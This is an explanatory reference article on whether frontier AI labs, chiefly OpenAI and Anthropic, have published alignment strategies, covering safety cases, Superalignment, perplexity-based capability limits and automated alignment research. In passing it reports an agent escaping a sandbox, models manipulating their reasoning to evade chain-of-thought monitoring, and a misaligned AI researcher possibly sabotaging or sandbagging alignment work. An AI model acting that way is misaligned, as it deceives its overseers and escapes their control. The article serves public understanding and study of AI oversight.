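# Published alignment strategies of frontier AI labs, and whether governments could require them

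## What an alignment strategy is and how to tell whether a lab has published one

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. An alignment strategy is a company's account of how it plans to keep its present and future systems aligned. The most relevant companies are the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some labs have published at least part of an alignment strategy, while others have published nothing or only documents that look like a strategy but aren't one.

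Kahn (2022), in the Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, defined the alignment problem as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its goals into it as programmers write out the steps of ordinary software. The model may therefore end up with goals its developers didn't intend, in which case it is misaligned. For example, models that learn from human ratings might learn to tell the raters what they want to hear, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

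The larger worry is about systems that outperform people. Ngo (2022) argued in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that realistic training could plausibly give such systems goals that people would find very undesirable, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Much of the concern is about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or switch off a system that is acting against their wishes. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a system does harm because a person asked it to.

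A lab's record with its current products is weak evidence about how its future models will behave. OpenAI's main alignment technique in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly. The technique works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI pointed out that they will struggle to do so once models take on tasks like finding every flaw in a large body of code. The company did not expect the technique to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Assessing a lab's approach to future models therefore requires knowing what it plans to do when its current methods stop working.

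Outsiders have few other ways of finding out. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written just after months of work on a project to inform the public about loss-of-control risk at AI companies, criticizes the limits on outside evaluators. Groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Legislators and journalists have less access than METR and depend almost entirely on what the labs choose to publish.

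### Documents that people mistake for a strategy

Labs publish a great deal about safety, but most of it is not an alignment strategy. The table lists the six kinds of document that people most easily mistake for one.

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What a reader cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards at set thresholds | Which abilities the lab tests for, and what it has said it will do on finding them | How the lab will get a model with those abilities to want the right things |
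| Model specification (Anthropic calls its own a constitution): a description of how a lab's models should behave | The behaviour the lab is aiming for | Whether training produces that behaviour, or how anyone would check in a system more capable than its testers |
| System card: the report on tests and safeguards published with a particular model | How that model did on the tests the lab ran | What the lab will do about the models after it |
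| Risk report: a periodic account of how much catastrophic risk a lab's systems pose now | The lab's own estimate of present danger, and its present measures | How the lab will hold the danger down in systems it has not yet built |
| Safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use | Why the lab thinks this system is safe in this setting | Anything about a different system or a different use |
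| Research agenda: a list of problems that a lab's researchers want to solve | What the researchers are working on | What the lab will do if the answers do not arrive in time |

The safety case, which comes from older industries, is the most demanding of the six documents. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) limits a safety case to one collection of AI systems, one setting and one "deployment window", the period in which the systems run. The developer has to argue that the chance of a catastrophe in that window is below an acceptable level. The paper gives 0.1% as an example. Extending the window means assessing the case again.

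Clymer and colleagues also sort the possible arguments by how capable the AI is. A developer can first argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, and later that monitoring and restrictions would stop it from causing one. Once neither argument holds, the developer has to show that the system can be trusted, or rely on the judgment of AI advisers that can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues think that strong arguments for the safety of very powerful systems will probably require research advances. In an alignment strategy, a lab would explain how it plans to get those advances and what it will do in the meantime. A lab can therefore write a sound safety case for its current model without having an alignment strategy.

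### How the demand for publication arose

OpenAI published its approach to alignment on its website on 24 August 2022, in a post by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The central idea was to build AI aligned well enough to help with the rest of alignment research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, did not think OpenAI's approach would work, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (December 2022), by their colleague Rob Bensinger, set out this view and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to produce and publish plans of their own. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither lab had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals inside each lab had plans or pieces of plans that the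 organisation had never agreed on.

Bensinger thought a lab should write a plan even though nobody should expect events to follow it. Writing one makes the lab put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice if two of them conflict. When new information comes in, the lab can see which assumption it affects and update its policies to match. Bensinger also thought it healthy for the field to argue about whole plans, and for labs to compete over whose was the most sensible.

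The challenge allowed a plan to branch where the lab expected to settle some uncertainty later, and it allowed the lab to be vague about sensitive parts. Bensinger gave two examples of good reasons for vagueness. A short public document may explain a good but strange idea badly and permanently put people off it. Some plans also depend on a lab's private view of how AGI will work, which would help others build more capable systems if it got out. A promise to work out how to build AGI first and be especially careful afterwards would not meet the challenge.

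MIRI did not show the post to the labs before publishing it, and some readers of the copy on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, objected. One commenter said they would be very surprised if Anthropic and DeepMind were doing little strategic thinking, but less surprised if the labs had no agreed view or no document setting it out. Bensinger replied that critics should not have to consult labs before criticizing them, and offered to amend the post if lab staff showed it to be wrong. The commenter may well have been right about the labs, but the case for publishing a strategy still holds, because outsiders cannot tell a lab with an unwritten plan from a lab with none.

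Other readers turned to OpenAI's post itself, and two of their complaints have aged well. One of them asked who endorsed the plan: was it the company's leadership, or only an alignment team with no say over how fast its colleagues built more capable models? The same reader complained that OpenAI had made several critical assumptions without any means of noticing if they turned out false, and wanted published predictions, a way of checking them and a procedure for changing course. (Someone also asked what MIRI's own plan for solving alignment was. The answer from MIRI's side was that it did not have one at the time, and that plans are crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not.)

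People kept asking labs for plans after the labs had published safety frameworks. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked AGI companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He called the frameworks a great step in the right direction but found them too thin to serve as plans. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but wrote in a personal capacity. In July 2026 David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of seven experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

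### Five questions

The test below is this reference's own. It draws on the arguments of 2022, and each question takes a yes or a no.

1. Does the organisation speak, and not just one employee?
2. Does the document cover systems more capable than today's?
3. Can a reader find in it the methods the lab means to use and the assumptions behind them?
4. Can a reader find in it what would show that the approach was failing, and what the lab would do then?
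5. Is it public and current?

A document is a published alignment strategy if the answer to all five questions is yes. A document with three or four yeses may still be worth reading, and each no identifies something to ask the lab for.

It can be hard to tell whether a document speaks for the company or only for the person who wrote it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists *The Urgency of Interpretability* as Anthropic's company strategy. That essay, about the need to understand the inner workings of AI models, is a post on the personal blog of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. One reason to count it is that a chief executive directs the money and the staff. But a company can drop a personal essay without announcing anything, and nobody can hold the next chief executive to it. The essay therefore fails the test, though it may be a good guide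 to what Anthropic's leadership was thinking. OpenAI's 2022 post passes because it appeared on the company's own site and uses "we" throughout, although the reader who asked about leadership's endorsement had a point.

A method should be something a researcher could start doing, and an assumption should be a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. An example of such an assumption is OpenAI's belief in 2022 that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it. To answer the question about failure, a lab has to do more than name a weakness. OpenAI listed several ways its approach might fall short, including that any AI able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use, but it did not commit to any particular response if that proved true.

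A document is "current" if the lab has not replaced it, withdrawn it, or plainly stopped working in the way it describes. A strategy can span several documents if the lab presents them as a single strategy. If a reader has to assemble it from a blog post, two papers and a conference talk, the lab has not yet put its assumptions in one place, which was the main reason for asking it to publish a strategy.

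The test is only whether a lab has published a strategy. It doesn't cover how specific the strategy is, whether it would work, or whether the lab acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expected OpenAI's plan to fail but still gave the company credit for publishing it.

### A framework that fails, and why lists of "safety plans" are full of them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fair test case because it includes safeguards against misaligned AI as well as malicious users. The framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each area.

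It does well on authorship, since it is company policy, and on future systems, since the Critical threshold describes abilities that no OpenAI model had reached at the time. It does less well on methods. OpenAI's listed safeguards against a misaligned model include these conditions: the model applies human values without being told to, it reliably follows instructions, oversight catches harmful actions, and the surrounding system contains the model. These describe the results OpenAI wants, not how it would achieve them. The 2022 post is more useful on that question because it at least names three kinds of training.

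The framework also does not meet the criterion on failure, though this is a closer call. It says OpenAI would halt training on a model with Critical capabilities. That is a real consequence, but it depends on the model having a dangerous ability, which a perfectly aligned model could also have. Signs of deception would count against releasing a particular model, but OpenAI does not say what it would then change about its alignment methods.

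The document was public and current in 2025. The Future of Life Institute has since named OpenAI among five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks, so the verdict applies only to the April 2025 text. It is not a criticism of that text as a safety framework, which has a different purpose from an alignment strategy.

Even so, lists of labs' "safety plans" commonly consist of this document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, though the labs themselves do not call them plans. The frameworks get listed partly because they are easy to put in a table. Each lab has one official framework with a title and a date, and all three have much the same structure. Strategies appear in blog posts and papers that may or may not be official, which is presumably why Amodei's essay has been treated as Anthropic's strategy. The law is another reason,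 as the Future of Life Institute connects the recent new and updated frameworks with approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

A reader who relies on such a list will credit labs with strategies they may not have. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gives a rough idea of how large the error could be, because its reviewers graded safety frameworks and "existential safety" separately. The best grade for frameworks was a B-, and two of the nine companies failed, while the best grade for existential safety was a D+, and six failed. The existential safety category covers more than strategy, and the grades depend largely on what companies disclose, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

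## OpenAI's published strategy

OpenAI has explained its thinking on alignment in posts published since August 2022. As of December 2026, it still relies on the central idea of the first post, automated alignment research, in which AI systems help align their successors. Much of the rest of its thinking has changed, including some of the original reasons for believing this approach would be safe.

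### Human feedback and Superalignment, 2022 to 2024

*Our approach to alignment research*, which OpenAI posted in August 2022, set out a plan with three parts. First, OpenAI would train models on human feedback. Second, it would train models to help people evaluate work that was too hard to judge unaided, which researchers call amplified or scalable oversight. Third, it would train models to do alignment research, while people spent more of their time reviewing the results. OpenAI had some evidence for the first two parts but only an argument for the third. Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had learned from human feedback, to those of a model a hundred times its size that had not. People also found about 50% more flaws in a model's writing when they had another model's criticisms to help them.

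The post described a direction for research but committed no money or staff to it and set no date. On 5 July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a team called Superalignment. Its goal was to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute (computing power) the company had secured by then.

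The team first aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, which OpenAI would then run on a great deal of compute. This required a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge, checks that the resulting model was aligned, and a stress test of the whole process. For the stress test, Leike and Sutskever planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether their methods could detect them.

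*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., December 2023) reports a well-known experiment by the team in which a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%. Outsiders had no good way to check the pledge, because OpenAI had not said how much compute it had in July 2023 or when the team would get its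 share. The four-year period ends in July 2027.

### The principles of 2025 and the plan of 2026

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which came out in March 2025 under the company's name, starts from a view about the pace of progress. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the present one and watching what happens, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company listed five principles:

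- Embracing uncertainty: OpenAI learns from testing and deployment as well as theory, and treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.
- Defense in depth: it stacks up safeguards so that an accident would require all of them to fail.
- Methods that scale: it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.
- Human control: people set the bounds on what AI may do, and can step in or switch a system off even if it can copy itself.
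- Community effort: it publishes safety research, funds work elsewhere and makes voluntary commitments.

The third principle contains most of the alignment strategy. OpenAI pointed to AI-written critiques and to its o1 model, whose reasoning it had used to improve the model's alignment. It believed that more intelligence could help align superintelligence, but added that this was "not yet proven". It also remarked that safety is harder to measure, and therefore to optimise, than skills like solving maths problems, a point that matters a good deal for automated alignment research.

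OpenAI was vaguer about what it would do if a model's risks outweighed its benefits. It might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had built instead of the model itself. OpenAI did not mention stopping, though its Preparedness Framework, published the following month, provided for halting training in some cases.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked the five principles and asked other labs for similar documents. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) he rejected two of their underlying assumptions. He thought that AI progress had already included several sudden jumps and would include more. He also did not see how AI could remain a "mere tool" that does what people direct it to do. The second disagreement is more fundamental, because most of what OpenAI wrote about human control assumes that people can keep directing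 the system.

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Built to benefit everyone: our plan*. Its priorities are presumably the three that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in September he had recently outlined with chief executive Sam Altman. Two of them are to spread the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and to give everyone a personal AGI. The other, which concerns alignment, is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to stay part of the process. In 2023 the goal had been an automated *alignment* researcher, whereas an automated AI researcher could just as easily work on making models more capable.

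### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki took over from Sutskever in May 2024. His essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) is OpenAI's fullest account of its alignment strategy since 2022, and by far the most worried. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the last three. He also expects AI to do a growing share of the work of building better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He bases this partly on internal results that he does not describe.

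Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, which includes working out what people want and knowing whose instructions take priority. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or when someone tries to trick it. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish its task on time could be said to have goal alignment but not value alignment. Pachocki accepts that the boundary can blur, but he generally means value alignment when he discusses the field's long-term importance.

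He considers generalisation the fundamental challenge. A model learns its values in training, and nobody can be sure they will carry over to new situations. As models get smarter, people give them higher-level work in less familiar settings, often alongside other AIs. Future models also need to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. This is hard to test because a model may realise it is being tested.

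According to Pachocki, developers rely on two classes of technique, each with a known weakness. One is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to achieve goals, usually by having another AI grade it against a written description of how it should behave. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on training covering enough situations. Pachocki's example is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

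The other class of techniques uses pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers can add text that encourages aligned behaviour, or steer the model towards a well-behaved character it has already learned from the text. But if they later train the model intensively enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to adjust its aligned-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

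OpenAI invests heavily in both. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, though he gives no figures in the essay. He also warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of capability.

OpenAI has to check its models by watching them, because it has no good theory of generalisation and little prospect of one soon without help from more powerful AI. Its main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The method depends on training that rewards only the result and not the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid any pressure to supervise what the model wrote there.

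OpenAI's evaluations now suggest that it can rely on this method less and less, and Pachocki gives several causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining makes them much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, perhaps by combining it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Until then, he expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how much monitoring can be trusted.

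In 2025 OpenAI said it wanted safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, but according to its chief scientist, its main monitoring method is becoming less effective as models improve.

Pachocki wants OpenAI to direct its increasingly automated research at alignment and monitoring, and to build safety cases for more capable systems as it goes. At the same time, he wants labs to slow down where necessary, under mandatory safety standards. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI, starting with cyberattacks, but he does not think this excuses recklessness. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

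The phrase "as needed" leaves almost everything to OpenAI's judgment. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the essay contains no numerical trigger for a pause, no set duration and no negotiated means of enforcement.

### Whether the essay speaks for the company

Pachocki signed the essay alone, and he makes its most striking claims in the first person singular. He writes "I believe" that no lab is ready to keep going at full speed, and "I expect and hope" that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But OpenAI published the essay on its own site, Pachocki leads the company's research, and he writes "we" or "OpenAI" when he describes its methods and priorities. The essay is therefore a better candidate for a statement of company strategy than Amodei's blog post on interpretability.

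Pachocki's "we" statements are probably best read as company strategy, and his "I" statements as his own views. The company strategy then includes OpenAI's investment in both classes of technique, its rule against supervising the chain of thought, its plan for an automated researcher and its promise to withhold scaling. The assessment of the state of the field is Pachocki's own, though an official could reasonably ask Altman whether the company shares it.

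On that reading, the essay satisfies four of the five test questions. It speaks for the organisation, covers more capable systems, sets out methods and assumptions, and is public and current. The fifth is whether it says what would show that the approach was failing and what the lab would then do. Pachocki names a warning sign, the decline of monitoring, and a response, withholding further scaling. He does not say how far monitoring would have to decline, so strictly the answer is no. OpenAI should be asked at what level of monitorability it would stop scaling.

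Even a company signature would not have guaranteed that the strategy would last. OpenAI announced Superalignment as a company, with its chief scientist's name and a numerical pledge attached, and ended it within a year.

### Limits on capability

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

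On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all frontier labs accept limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and OpenAI, puts forward two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and labs could loosen these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive capability threshold.

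Even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to a passage that Faisal (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. In the 2025 principles, OpenAI had mainly treated loss of control as something that misaligned AI might cause.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. Pachocki (2026) had made the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. During pretraining a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity describes how well it predicts text that it has not seen before. OpenAI reports the logarithm, also known as cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens it is usually calculated as

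log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token), taken over all N tokens,

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI's published figures come from a set of its own internal source code, on which GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to the German site KIberblick in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). On the usual definition that is a perplexity of about 2.7. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time.

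Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that developers' other techniques mostly harness it. Under his proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still monitor what models do. *An Alien Mind* explains why that would come first. If nobody can predict how a model's values will generalise, a lab needs monitoring to find out whether its other safeguards have worked. Pachocki also attributed part of the decline in chain-of-thought monitoring to better pretraining, so limiting pretraining would directly address one cause.

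The most detailed criticism so far comes from a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) found three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to teach it to solve problems and write code. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

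Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

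OpenAI's own data support the first objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, scored about the same. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved up to late 2025, including its reasoning models. Mowshowitz also noted that labs divide text into tokens differently and use different training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted that, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. The test set is also private, so other labs cannot simply run their own models on it.

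The measure still seems worth having as one among several. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz wants every lab to publish its scores, mainly to show how each lab's models change over time. Publishing the measure put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors now know more about its progress.

The larger gaps are in the proposal itself. Constantin noted that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not. The proposal leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh but hard to dispute for now, since OpenAI could start training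 a much larger model tomorrow without breaching the proposal. The company has connected monitorability to a stopping point, which Pachocki had not quite done in September, but it has not put a number on either.

### The bet on automated alignment research

Limits and pauses allow more time for alignment research, and OpenAI's main idea for using that time is to have AI do much of the research. The strategy depends heavily on whether that works.

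Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI made the classic objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would itself be too dangerous to trust before people had solved alignment. A weaker AI would be safer but could not do the job. A misaligned AI researcher could undermine the work without rebelling openly, by proposing a training method with a subtle flaw or putting less effort into the work that mattered, and its supervisors would have to notice.

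OpenAI replied in 2022 that a system could be useful for alignment research without being dangerous. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and such a narrow system should be easier to align than a general one. Language models were not independent agents with goals of their own, and they could do alignment research without unrestricted access to the internet. People could also check the work, which OpenAI thought would be much easier than producing it.

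Parts of that reply are out of date. Pachocki now describes models that operate computers, collaborate with each other and carry out research projects, and in September one of OpenAI's agents escaped its sandbox. The reply now depends mainly on checking. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, offers a newer version of the reply, discussed in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Barak thinks AI systems can help monitor and control other AI systems, so that people stay in charge and aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones. He thinks the world is not currently on course for this.

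Experiments in 2026 tested parts of the bet. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment work when there is a score to improve. But people had already identified these failures and knew how to measure them. Pachocki worries about failures that appear for the first time in unfamiliar situations, in far more capable models.

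Researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and models do much worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck typically shifts a score by about five points, so 60% is not far above what guessing could produce. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Astra scored below 50%, and the other two scored near it. These scores may partly reflect noise, but they show no sign that newer models are getting better at this.

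OpenAI said in 2025 that safety is harder to measure than maths and so harder to optimise, and Pachocki said in September that current methods improve easily measured abilities fastest. If both claims are right, automated research may speed up capabilities work, where progress is often easy to score, more than alignment work. People would then have to judge most of the alignment work themselves, while AI produced proposals faster than they could read them.

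Neither study tests the trust objection directly. To do so, researchers would have to give a deliberately misaligned model a research job and see whether their checks caught its sabotage, much as Leike and Sutskever proposed in 2023 for their stress tests. On the evidence so far, a lab can reasonably use AI for alignment work whose results people can measure. Letting AI choose the research agenda or decide when the problem is solved would be much harder to defend.

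Mowshowitz (2026), in a response also titled *An Alien Mind*, also objects that building an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to building an AI that can improve AI, and that OpenAI is not trying to avoid building the latter kind of AI. Pachocki more or less confirms this when he says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has not made that a priority, because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself.

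By 4 December Mowshowitz was summing up AI companies' strategies as "The Plan is No Plan", meaning that most of them do not want to hand control to AI but have no better idea. He thought Barak's post was excellent but put it in the same category because, in his view, it amounts to improving existing techniques bit by bit and hoping for the best, and it requires a cap on the rate of progress that Barak does not know how to set. This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which has named its methods and admitted that an important one is getting weaker. But if automated alignment research fails, OpenAI's only published alternative is to slow down, and it has not said when or for how long.

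## Anthropic's published strategy

Anthropic's account of its alignment strategy is spread over a 2023 company statement, two essays by an employee, a safety framework, a list of dated goals and the chief executive's blog, while OpenAI's fullest account of its own strategy is a single essay. The list of goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is the most useful to outsiders because Anthropic reports publicly on whether it has met them. But since 19 October 2026 the roadmap has contained very little about alignment.

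### Three scenarios

Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, three months after MIRI's challenge. It described three scenarios for how hard alignment could turn out to be, and what the company would do in each. Anthropic did not claim to know which scenario was true.

In the optimistic scenario, the alignment techniques of the time are already nearly good enough. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which a model learns by judging answers against written principles. The main dangers would be misuse and social disruption, so Anthropic would shift its alignment effort towards reducing those harms and speeding up the benefits of AI.

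In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to other developers.

In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn others. If controlling such a system were only close to unsolvable, the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept trying to solve the problem.

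Anthropic did not know which scenario was real, so it chose to do two kinds of research, one to make AI systems safer and one to measure how safe they are. Measurement is valuable in every scenario. It can demonstrate that a system is safe if alignment is easy, and Anthropic would use it to convince everyone else that alignment is impossible if that is the case.

This is a better answer to the question about failure than OpenAI gave in 2022, because Anthropic said how it would respond if its methods failed. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until AI was already very powerful, and concluded that it should assume the worst until it had enough evidence to the contrary. It did not say what evidence would be enough, or what result would persuade it that alignment was unsolvable and so trigger its response.

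### Two essays by Sam Bowman

Sam Bowman set out a more detailed plan in *The Checklist* (2024), which he wrote while leading a safety research group at Anthropic. The essay lists what Anthropic, or a developer like it, would have to achieve for superhuman AI to go well. It divides the work into three "chapters" according to how capable the best models are. The dividing line is transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace a person in any remote job, including AI research.

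In the first chapter, preparation, staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints, because Bowman thought a lab without access to the best models could do little useful safety work. Researchers would also have to mostly solve alignment for early transformative AI, chiefly through scalable oversight. They would build safeguards in case they fell short, strong enough to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it was trying to. The rest of the chapter is largely about proving this to others, with safety cases, better interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and trusted outside bodies to judge the evidence. Bowman also wanted the company to prepare financially and technically for a pause.

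In the second chapter, AI systems that can do research at about human level would do much of the remaining alignment work, while people kept enough understanding to judge the results. By the end of this chapter, Bowman wrote, researchers must have "fully, perfectly" solved either alignment or a related problem such as corrigibility, which means making an AI that lets people correct it.

The third chapter, when models are broadly superhuman, has no checklist. By then it would probably be too late to recover from a major mistake, and Bowman hoped Anthropic could hand the biggest decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

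Anthropic therefore makes the same central bet as OpenAI, at least in Bowman's version, and has the same problem of checking AI's work. Anthropic now thinks AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which would leave only a few months before the end of Bowman's preparation chapter.

*Putting up Bumpers*, which Bowman published on Anthropic's alignment science blog in April 2025, is about what to do if nobody solves alignment before the first human-level systems arrive. The name comes from the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would accept that a first attempt at alignment may miss, and concentrate on catching and correcting the misses:

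1. Start with a pretrained model.
2. Train it to be helpful, honest and harmless using the best methods available.
3. Audit it for misalignment at several points, using many methods in parallel.
4. If there are warning signs, find out roughly what caused them.
5. Go back to an earlier stage of training and try again with what the audit taught.
6. Repeat until the audits find nothing. If the same failures keep coming back, change plans and explain why alignment looks so difficult.
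7. Release the model while monitoring it closely, and return to step 4 if new warning signs appear.

Bowman hypothesized that this process would probably succeed after a fairly small number of attempts, and that the resulting model would very likely be aligned. A lab should trust a clean audit less if it took many attempts to get one, which is a good reason to publish the number of attempts. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, a developer will need about two attempts on average, and about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer will need about seven attempts on average, and 31% of the models that pass will be misaligned.

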